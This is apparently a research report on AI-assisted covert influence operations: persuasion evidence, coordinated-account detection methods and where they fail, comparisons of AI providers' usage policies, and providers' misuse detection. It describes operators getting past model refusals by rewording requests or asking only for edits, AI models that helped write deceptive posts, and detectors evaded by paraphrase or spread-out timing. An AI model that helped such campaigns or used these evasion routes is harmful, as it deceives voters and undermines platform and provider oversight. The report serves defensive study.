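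The large effects reported in *Science* are especially hard to reproduce in a social media feed, because they came from conversations in which a model could answer objections and present many facts, while a tweet has room for only one or two. Participants also reported their opinions to the experimenters, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. A reported opinion about a policy is easier to change than a vote.

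Evidence from a real campaign supports this caution. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of 1,496 Americans with records of which posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency could have appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election campaign. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of the heavily exposed users were committed Republicans, whom the agency had little need to persuade. Posts from politicians and ordinary news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, but the study covered only Twitter and could have missed a small effect or one that spread through news coverage.

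Some covert operations come closer to the conditions of the conversation experiments. The agent that imitated an Iranian activist held private discussions with people who already trusted the activist. That trust gave them a reason to read its messages, and they had no reason to suspect that a machine was writing them. Such an operation could be very persuasive, but the network appears to have reached only dozens of people this way.

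### False consensus without argument

Persuasion experiments may also measure the wrong effect. Fake accounts can make an opinion seem widely held, and readers may then adopt it without considering any argument. This is what Schroeder and colleagues fear most from AI swarms. A message that fails to persuade people in a survey could still persuade them in a feed if hundreds of apparent strangers repeat it.

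There is good evidence that signs of popularity influence people, even when nobody offers them an argument. In a 2013 experiment, Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing website a single positive vote as soon as they were posted. The experiment covered about 100,000 comments over five months, and the extra vote raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. A single negative vote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

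The experiment measured how people rated comments, and their political beliefs may be harder to change. Fake accounts also can't mislead many readers about public opinion if they mostly reply to one another, and Anthropic found that the Kenyan operation failed to reach real people. The Malaysian platform's artificial views could be more effective, because they would make a real politician's account look popular to people who were already visiting it.

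No published experiment has tested whether a network of AI personas can change political beliefs by posing as a majority on a real platform. A realistic test would require deceiving many users about what their fellow citizens think, which raises the same ethical problem as the Reddit experiment. The simulations described earlier avoid this problem, but their designers had to assume how people respond to a crowd.

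### Effects on elections and on individual people

None of the 14 operations in the table reached Category Six, which requires a concrete effect on policy or events, or a credible risk of one. Such an effect on an election would be very difficult to prove. Drozdiak points out that an operation may aim to change opinion on a broad subject, such as American support for Ukraine, without focusing on a particular race. Even when an operation attacks one candidate, researchers cannot rerun the election without it to see whether the result changes.

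A small effect could still decide a close election. If a million people vote and the margin is 1 per cent, switching 5,001 votes from the winner to the runner-up reverses the result. An operation that changes the vote of one viewer in a thousand would have to reach about five million voters to do this, which is more than the whole electorate. An operation that changes one in a hundred would have to reach about 500,000. Nobody has shown that a covert operation in 2026 achieved either rate.

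Operations that target individuals need much smaller audiences. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that a ChatGPT user described to OpenAI aimed to silence dissidents, which did not require winning over the public. The user claimed that operators had provoked one critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X, then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. The user also claimed that operators had created dozens of accounts that imitated Hui's. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but in late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for Hui's name showed the imitators first.

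## How social platforms detect coordinated accounts

A platform that examines one account at a time can easily restrict a real user like Hui Bo and overlook the imitators, because a well-made persona looks like an ordinary user. Investigators therefore compare accounts and look for groups that behave too much alike to be independent. Platforms don't publish the details of their systems, but academic researchers have described a standard method and tested it against campaigns written by AI.

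### Comparing accounts step by step

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method that later studies build on. An investigator first guesses what the operators are doing, then picks actions that would reveal it, such as sharing the same links, using the same hashtags or posting at the same times. It is not unusual for one person to change a username, but Pacheco and colleagues found 23 Twitter accounts that had taken the same username within five days.

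The investigator then counts how often each account performed each action, and gives rare actions more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the weight

ln(1 + N/n),

where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. Multiplying each count by its weight turns an account into a list of numbers. The similarity of two accounts, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

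(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)).

It is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they did the same things in the same proportions.

Suppose that a collection of 1,000 accounts includes these three:

| Item | Accounts that used it | Weight | Uses by A | Uses by B | Uses by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election hashtag | 500 | 1.10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Link to an obscure website | 5 | 5.30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
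| Link to a newspaper | 100 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without the weights, A is exactly as similar to B as to C, at 0.80. With them, A becomes (4.39, 10.61, 0) and B becomes (1.10, 10.61, 0), and their similarity is

(4.39 × 1.10 + 10.61 × 10.61) / (11.48 × 10.66) = 0.96.

The similarity between A and C falls to 0.26 because they share only a hashtag that half of the accounts used. B and C score 0.07.

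Next, the investigator drops every pair below a threshold, such as 0.9, which leaves only the link between A and B. Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5 or 1 per cent of pairs in several of their case studies. Accounts that remain linked, directly or through others, form a cluster, which a person then inspects. A real study would exclude all three accounts in the example for lack of evidence, since Silva and colleagues require at least ten relevant posts per account.

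Researchers have adapted the method to other actions and platforms. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) counts retweets made within ten seconds of the original post. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) applies the method to a video platform and describes a cluster of accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags.

A fixed similarity threshold is more likely to flag busy accounts by mistake, because two people who each use hashtags hundreds of times will share many popular ones by chance. Silva and colleagues estimated how much similarity chance produces by randomly reassigning hashtags among accounts while keeping each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity about the same. The typical similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both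 had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce such a score less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair.

Even with this correction, the results vary widely. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts from nine operations alongside ordinary users who had discussed similar topics. The best version of their method scored about 0.75 on average. This score is the chance that the method ranks a random operation account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation but 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operators. About half of the operations' accounts had too little activity to score.

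### What AI-written text hides

A model that rewords every post leaves no identical text for software to match. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw this in 2020 and suggested looking at the order of hashtags, which they expected paraphrasing to leave unchanged.

Paraphrasing doesn't change when accounts post, whose posts they re-share, when they were created or which computers they use. Publication times, shared hosting and creation dates exposed LKM's network, for example. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the campaign's agents' re-sharing became more synchronised as they learned more about their teammates and strategy.

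*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) tested several detectors on 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT text to promote cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content, and on an equal number of genuine accounts. Comparing hashtags found only 21 per cent of the bots, but comparing retweets or posting times found nearly all of them, with almost no false alarms, because the bots constantly amplified one another.

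The same detectors did much worse on 32 operations from Twitter's archives. Ariyarathne and colleagues scored each detector by combining the share of fake accounts it found with the share of flagged accounts that were fake. The retweet detector's average fell from 0.99 to 0.53, and it found nothing in nine of the operations. The timing detector's average fell from 0.99 to 0.76. The operators' tactics therefore seem to matter more than whether AI writes the text. Ariyarathne and colleagues scored 0.88 with a detector that measures how much each account's habits change over time.

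Unusual consistency may also be a clue. Olejnik suggests that a persona whose style and opinions stay the same in every discussion may be automated. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that some bots changed their behaviour much less than people do, but others changed it much more.

Platforms can also compare login addresses, devices and payments, which outsiders can't see. Meta reported in August 2026 that every covert network in its latest report had used generative AI, and that it had found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. This is good evidence that such signals still work, but it doesn't show how often they work.

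Operators try to disguise these signals. An Iranian network aimed at Africa used proxy servers and separate devices to reduce the overlap between its accounts. Meta also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan. It thinks somebody was probably storing them until they looked old enough to use. It reported the case as fraud, but accounts like these would also make creation dates less useful for finding influence operations.

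### The 2026 Telegram test

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran the most direct test of detectors against AI-written campaigns in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added fictional campaigns to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which mixed invented stories with ordinary posts about the day's news. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all of the campaign text. Because the researchers had made the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were part of one.

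The table uses the same kind of score as Silva and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector compares | Favourable case | Score | Harder case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | A shared link | 1.00 | No shared link | About chance |
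| Similar wording | Reworded stories about a named organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded vague rumours | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One campaign post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Detection based on when accounts post still works if the text is paraphrased, but only when the operators post at about the same time. The most robust detector compared the meaning of posts. It matched the same claim in English and Russian, so translation didn't hide a campaign.

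The scores in the bottom row overstate how well detection works. When each channel made one campaign post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 per cent of the real ones. For a campaign of ten channels, that threshold would flag eight of them along with about 32 real channels.

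The detector falsely flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 16 per cent of pro-Russian channels, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the war of June 2025, however, the detector that compares wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that repeat the same news agencies' reports resemble one another whatever their politics, so a detector can appear biased even if nobody designed it to be.

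The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, whereas a real operator may use accounts that are years old. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram where one model wrote both the campaigns and most of the ordinary channels. Every detector failed there. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. Real users don't all rely on one model, but campaigns may become harder to find as more people write with AI.

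### False alarms and real activists

Coordinated fake accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the real accounts. It would flag 900 fake accounts and 4,995 real ones.

- Fake accounts flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
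- Real accounts flagged: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995
- Share of flagged accounts that are fake: 900 / (900 + 4,995) = 15 per cent

If the platform banned every flagged account, it would remove more than five real users for each fake one. To make even half of the flags correct, it would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.09 per cent.

Academic tests often hide this problem. Ariyarathne and colleagues used equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, so a detector that flagged every account would have been right half the time. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that comparing bots with randomly chosen users also inflates the results, and recommends testing detectors on real people who post as often as bots do.

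A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 5,895 flagged accounts, it would flag 810 fakes and only about 25 real users. But someone who shares a campaign's hashtags probably shares its links too, so a second similarity test would flag many of the same innocent people.

Activists are especially likely to be flagged by several tests at once. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for matching hashtag sequences before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts. They had all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that, after a shooting death, sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws. The accounts were plainly coordinated, but this doesn't show that any of them were fake. In data on the Hong Kong protests, the method found clusters on both sides.

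Detectors can also mistake people persuaded by a campaign for its members. In the Telegram simulation, some ordinary channels repeated a campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as members.

For these reasons, Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting clusters by hand, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn against using any of their detectors without human review. A reviewer can look for evidence that similarity scores leave out, such as a stolen photograph, a shared payment card or a public page where activists organise. At ten minutes per account, reviewing the 5,895 flagged accounts would take one person about six months. Reviewing whole clusters is faster, but a mistake then affects everyone in the cluster. According to its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta combines expert investigators, who look for new behaviour, with automated detection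 on a larger scale.

### What platforms publish about removals

Meta gives the most detail, usually reporting each network's country of origin, target, number of accounts and followers, and any spending on advertisements. In the first half of 2026, for example, it removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli influence-for-hire operation. The network's automated accounts posted AI-written comments to make its main accounts look popular. Meta also shares technical indicators, such as web domains, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used to publish its reports every quarter, but Meta (2026) lists only two between June 2025 and mid-May 2026.

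Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code on disinformation that it had acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fakes made up 4 to 5 per cent of daily users. The totals don't show how many of these accounts belonged to influence operations.

Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of its content removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. The estimate is not specific to influence operations, so nobody outside the company knows how often Meta wrongly removes accounts for coordination.

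Google lists more removals but says less about each. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* (2025) counted 18,532 terminated YouTube channels in one quarterly bulletin, most of them linked to Russia. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 110 channels linked to Chile that attacked one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another. A typical entry gives the number of channels, the country, the language and the political slant, but not the evidence that the channels were coordinated.

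TikTok now regularly lists the covert networks it has removed, with their size and presumed origin. X publishes the number of accounts it suspends for manipulation and spam, and occasionally announces individual removals. Twitter, before it became X, released the posts of the networks it took down, which let outsiders check its conclusions.

### What EU law requires and researchers can see

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake or automated accounts. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish figures on their moderation twice a year. The Act doesn't ban coordinated inauthentic behaviour as such, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide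 turnover for breaching these obligations. When a platform suspends an account, the user is generally entitled to a reason and an appeal, which gives a wrongly flagged activist some protection.

The act also gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests and meet certain other conditions can ask large platforms for public data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. Both routes are for studying risks within the EU, so they offer little help to someone investigating an operation in Kenya or Malaysia. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

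Researchers can still collect some material themselves. Antonakaki and Ioannidis downloaded every message from the channels they studied through Telegram's official interface, but Telegram publishes no data on removals that could confirm which channels were fake. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compares accounts' hashtags, links, wording and images on X. Such studies usually cover one platform at a time, and Olejnik and colleagues note that outsiders may be unable to follow a campaign that moves between platforms.

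Researchers need examples of confirmed operations to test a detector. Silva and colleagues, Ariyarathne and colleagues, and Di Marco and colleagues all used the same public collection of operations that Twitter had identified. Silva and colleagues say that platforms' secrecy makes data on past and current operations extremely difficult to obtain. The collection includes only operations that Twitter caught, so a detector could perform well on all of them and still miss the kind that Twitter missed.

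## What AI providers' rules forbid

Social platforms apply their rules to existing accounts and posts, while an AI provider can set rules for an earlier stage, when someone asks a model to write the posts or build the software that manages them. Providers put these rules in a usage policy that customers accept to get access. Anthropic's and Google's policies target deception, so a customer may campaign for a candidate but may not invent supporters. OpenAI also forbids a whole category of political use, so a campaign can break its rules even if it signs every message.

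### Anthropic's change of design

Anthropic also used to ban this category. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published a month before that year's presidential election, said customers could not use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic dropped the ban in the policy that took effect on 15 September 2025. Its *Usage Policy update* (2025) says it did so because the blanket rule had also limited legitimate uses.

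The 2025 version still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed this rule too in the current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026. A campaign can now have Claude write a different message for each voter, as long as it is open about who is speaking and follows privacy law.

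Anthropic relaxed its rules on campaigning but made its rules on deception more explicit. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited networks of fake accounts and news sites, but the relevant rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. They are now in one section, which applies to both political and commercial deception.

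The new section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from creating fake personas, accounts, outlets or organisations to mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely a view is held, or whether they are dealing with a human. Anthropic gives sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews as examples. Customers may not hide who sponsors a message meant to sway the public or officials, as the UAE-linked user did with the testimony on Sudan. They also may not spread content through supposedly independent outlets to disguise a common source, as LKM did with its newsrooms.

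Some clauses cover people who publish nothing themselves. Anthropic bans building or maintaining tools for deceptive campaigns, and separately bans marketing, selling or raising money for them. The Turkish vendor of the Malaysian election platform would have broken both rules even if no customer had used the platform.

Another clause bars customers from filling the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. Because the clause requires misrepresentation, a state broadcaster that published thousands of pages under its own name, hoping that chatbots would cite them, would not break it, though it might break Anthropic's separate ban on disinformation.

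Anthropic's election rules forbid false statements about candidates and voting, attempts to keep people from voting through deception or intimidation, and material that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet. They also forbid automated calls and messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, but they don't limit how many messages a campaign may send if it tells voters that an AI wrote them.

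Rijo also points out that the current list of high-risk uses no longer includes automatically generated content for publication. The 2025 version included it, and required human review and a notice that AI had produced the content. An openly automated news site therefore has fewer duties than before, but LKM's sites would still be forbidden because they invented reporters and hid their common owner.

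### OpenAI's ban on a category

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. Another clause bans deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation on any subject.

The political clause is the same in OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025, when the company adopted a single set of rules for all its products. The latest revision mainly concerns children, high-stakes decisions, national security and the use of OpenAI's output to train other models. OpenAI was already concerned about mass-produced posts in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, when it clarified that developers could not use its models to build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts.

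OpenAI bans political campaigning, but its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the term to generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may therefore use ChatGPT to write internal memos, analyse polls, brainstorm slogans, and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts or social media posts at scale, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters.

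These limits apply to every user, including ordinary supporters, and to messages tailored to particular voters "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI does not define lobbying in the article, so the scope of that ban is less clear. It surely covers a company's mass mailing to legislators, but probably not a citizen's letter to a representative about a closed bus route, even though the citizen is also trying to influence an official.

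### Google, xAI and the open-weight licences

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and has not changed since. It is much shorter than the other two. It bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" and several kinds of misleading claim, most of them only when made "in order to deceive". The misleading claims include those about democratic processes and claims that a human alone created AI-generated content. The policy does not mention campaigning, lobbying, sponsorship or astroturfing.

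Google's rule on impersonation covers "an individual (living or dead)", which leaves out invented people. A covert campaign's 50 fake voters would probably fall under the general ban on deceptive actions instead, but a policy that names the practice leaves a customer less room to argue. When Google introduced this wording, it said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language without adding rules or changing enforcement.

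xAI, the company behind the Grok models, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 14 August 2026 and applies to consumers, developers and businesses. It opens with a promise to "maximize your control over how you use our Service", as long as the use is lawful and "responsible and safe for humanity". Apart from the company's name, this introduction matches that of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Violations can cost a customer the account.

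For an open-weight model, the licence takes the place of a usage policy. Meta attached an acceptable use policy to Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. The policy forbids disinformation, impersonation without permission, passing off the model's output as human, and fake online engagement such as false reviews, but it has no rule on campaigning or lobbying.

Other developers impose fewer conditions than Meta, or none. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that prohibited uses such as spreading verifiably false information to harm others. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires users only to keep the copyright and licence notices. Alibaba's Qwen3 and the French company Mistral's Small 3, both from 2025, carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Neither licence restricts political or deceptive use. An operator who runs R1, Qwen3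 or Small 3 privately can therefore use it to create fake voters without breaking the developer's rules.

The table compares the four sets of rules that list specific prohibitions. A practice that a company does not name may still fall under its general ban on deception.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake personas | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
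| Coordinated accounts | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Astroturfing | Named | Named in the campaigning article | Not named | Partly, as fake engagement |
| Concealed sponsorship | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Impersonating real people | Named | Named | Named, if meant to deceive | Named |
| Election interference | Named, with examples | Named | Partly, as misleading claims about democratic processes | Not named |
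| Campaigning or lobbying as such | Allowed | Banned, though campaigning only at scale | Not named | Not named |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reserve the right to make exceptions to their rules. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, and Google may allow such uses where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. None of the three companies says in its policy whether a government could get an exception for covert influence.

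### Four requests

The two designs lead to different outcomes for some simple requests. Suppose a model receives four requests. A candidate wants a speech to give under their own name. A second user wants 50 posts supporting the candidate, each in the voice of a different invented citizen. A coffee brand wants 20 five-star reviews from customers who don't exist. A lobbyist wants a letter that urges a legislator to vote against a bill but doesn't name a client.

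| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed speech | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 50 invented citizens | Forbidden if the posts are to pass as real | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
| Fake reviews | Forbidden by name | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden as deception |
| Letter with no client named | Forbidden if the lobbyist is hiding the client | Forbidden as lobbying | Forbidden only if it deceives |

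All three policies allow the speech, but OpenAI's does not allow the candidate to have ChatGPT turn it into separate emails to young renters, pensioners and shop owners. OpenAI counts that as scaled campaign messaging, even if every email is truthful and signed. Anthropic's policy allows the candidate to use Claude for the same emails.

The fake reviews produce the least disagreement because the request itself is deceptive. But if someone who had bought the coffee asked for help with a review, the prompt might look much like one of the brand's, even though the brand's reviewers are invented.

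Claude can tell almost nothing from the prompt about whether the lobbyist's letter breaks Anthropic's rule, because the instructions would be the same whether or not the client was hidden. If the letter goes out on the letterhead of a firm whose clients are in a public register, or the lobbyist has already told the legislator who the client is, nobody is concealing anything. If the lobbyist works for a foreign ministry and means to keep the legislator from finding out, the same letter breaks the rule on hidden sponsorship. OpenAI's policy bans lobbying even for disclosed clients, so the client's identity makes no difference.

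Facts outside the prompt can also make a suspicious request acceptable. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, for example, had a model write their fictional campaigns only to test detectors. A novelist might ask a model for 50 quarrelling citizens to use in a chapter. Anthropic's rule on fake personas covers only those intended to mislead people, and its rule on disinformation exempts clearly disclosed fiction and satire. But a user who wants to deceive voters can also claim to be writing a novel.

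A category ban reduces this problem. If someone asks for 500 text messages urging voters to support a candidate, OpenAI doesn't need to know whether the sender will sign them. Cases at the edge of the category are still difficult. The partisan app that Kunst and colleagues describe gives thousands of real supporters a personal caption about a tax bill. If the captions were about a candidate or a ballot measure, they would be scaled campaign messaging. A bill before a legislature is neither, so to forbid the captions OpenAI would have to treat them as lobbying, although the supporters are addressing their friends and not legislators. Because the accounts are genuine, Anthropic's policy would forbid the app only if it hid its sponsor or misled people about how widely the view was held.

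### Refusals and country bans

A usage policy sets rules for customers, but providers train their models on separate guidelines for answering requests. OpenAI publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec. Because the two are separate, a model can refuse something the policy permits or help with something the policy forbids. Anthropic tells users in its policy that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Claude helped with something Anthropic's policy forbids when it wrote the Kenyan tweets, even though the user had asked for posts that would look spontaneous.

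Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that in early 2026 the company tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction.

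These tests give a model the whole campaign as its task. Operators often ask for help with only part of a campaign. For example, one user had ChatGPT edit status reports after it refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister.

Anthropic restricts access by country through its Supported Regions Policy, which is separate from its usage policy and lists where it offers its products. Customers may not use Claude or give others access to it in breach of the Supported Regions Policy. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the restriction to companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China.

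A provider that enforces a country ban doesn't have to prove deception. The people in China who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and write complaints about American data centres were breaking OpenAI's access rules whatever they typed. A student in Shanghai who uses a VPN to get help with an essay breaks the same rules. A country ban doesn't stop LKM in France or the tweet writer in Kenya, who lived where Claude was available.

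### The cost to honest campaigners

OpenAI's rule burdens people who aren't deceiving anyone. A town council candidate with two volunteers and no budget can't have ChatGPT write campaign emails to different groups of voters, while a richer opponent can hire a writer. One more ban will hardly deter a covert operator who is already breaking the rules on deceit, so it mainly restricts campaigns that are willing to obey it.

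OpenAI answers that the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. It adds that campaigns can still use its tools for research and administration, and that this leaves staff more time to meet voters. The company does not explain what would count as having adapted, or when it would lift the limits.

Research on persuasion offers a better argument for the ban. The most persuasive model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was also often wrong, so a campaign chatbot could mislead many voters even if it openly carried the candidate's name. Anthropic also forbids false political information, but to enforce that rule it would have to find the errors in the chatbot's conversations, whereas OpenAI can object to the chatbot itself. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive, so Anthropic's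 decision to allow personalised messages is less worrying than it sounds.

Anthropic's figures suggest that abuse is a tiny part of political use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting, while requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002 per cent of conversations, or roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections. The comparison exaggerates how much legitimate use a category ban would block, since many of those people were asking where candidates stood on an issue, which OpenAI also allows. The comparison also leaves out software that sends prompts to Claude directly, the method LKM used to produce its articles.

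## How providers detect and stop operations

Anthropic found that about 20 in every million conversations broke its election rules, and many of these looked much like ordinary requests. Providers train their models to refuse some requests, and they run software that flags suspicious conversations and accounts. Investigators follow up the most serious cases. They look for where the operators' text has been published, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts, and share details with other companies. They then use what they have learned to build new detectors.

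### From a flag to an investigation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that people who plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its material all leave signals that the company trains its systems to detect. Software can check far more conversations than people can, but violations are so rare that most of the conversations it flags will be harmless. Platforms have the same problem when they search for fake accounts. Suppose a million conversations include 20 violations, and a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into suspicious and harmless, catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. It would flag 18 violations and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be right.

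Counting flags across a whole account helps distinguish operators from harmless users. With the same classifier, a harmless user who has 100 conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), but only a 0.015 per cent chance of three or more. An operator whose 100 conversations all broke the rules would collect about 90 flags. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. A political scientist who studies propaganda may trigger the classifier every week, so a person still has to find out what the user is doing.

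Account details can help providers detect operations. OpenAI describes users who wrote to American officials and analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, possibly to recruit them as sources. The users typed in Simplified Chinese characters, although Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones, were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, and connected through VPNs. Many innocent people do each of these things, but together they made it look doubtful that the users were in Hong Kong.

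Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with outside tips, and two began with what the company calls internal detections. The company credits the other five to its own investigations. Its descriptions are too brief to show how much of the work was automatic.

### What the models refused

Most of the refusals in the 2026 cases concerned requests that named a victim or openly described a deception. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, but the same group of users got it to write comments blaming data centres for electricity bills. Anthropic reports that Claude declined several requests from the user who was trying to recruit informants in Syria, including requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas at scale. Claude still drafted the recruitment messages and, playing an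 Arabic-speaking consultant, checked whether they were convincing.

Sometimes a model fulfilled only part of a request. Another group of users in China asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. OpenAI says the model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it.

Operators whose requests were refused tended to soften the wording or ask for something smaller, as the Turkish vendor of the Malaysian platform did. The Chinese user who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi first gave ChatGPT a six-part plan that included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report that covered five of the six parts and asked ChatGPT only to improve the writing.

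These cases can't show how often models refuse, because neither company counts the similar requests that its models granted. Anthropic's tests from early 2026, in which its latest models refused nearly every task in an automated campaign, give a better indication. But even a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent user. If a model refuses 90 per cent of attempts and the outcome of each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten wordings has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, a model that has refused one wording will often refuse the next for the same reason, and a provider's software can detect a string of refusals.

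A refusal does not always lead to an immediate ban. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan against Takaichi, but the user still had access two weeks later. An earlier ban would have kept the user from using ChatGPT as an editor, but it would not have stopped the campaign, and OpenAI might never have learned of it.

### Plans, drafts and reports to managers

Internal documents are the best evidence that a provider has and a platform lacks. In Trolling Stone, the operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out a set of instructions. According to OpenAI, the instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to send daily progress reports. The person behind No Bell, the operation aimed at African news sites, usually wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in edits and feedback from a manager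 in Russian. A platform could have found that No Bell's pages worked together, but it could not have learned about the manager from their posts.

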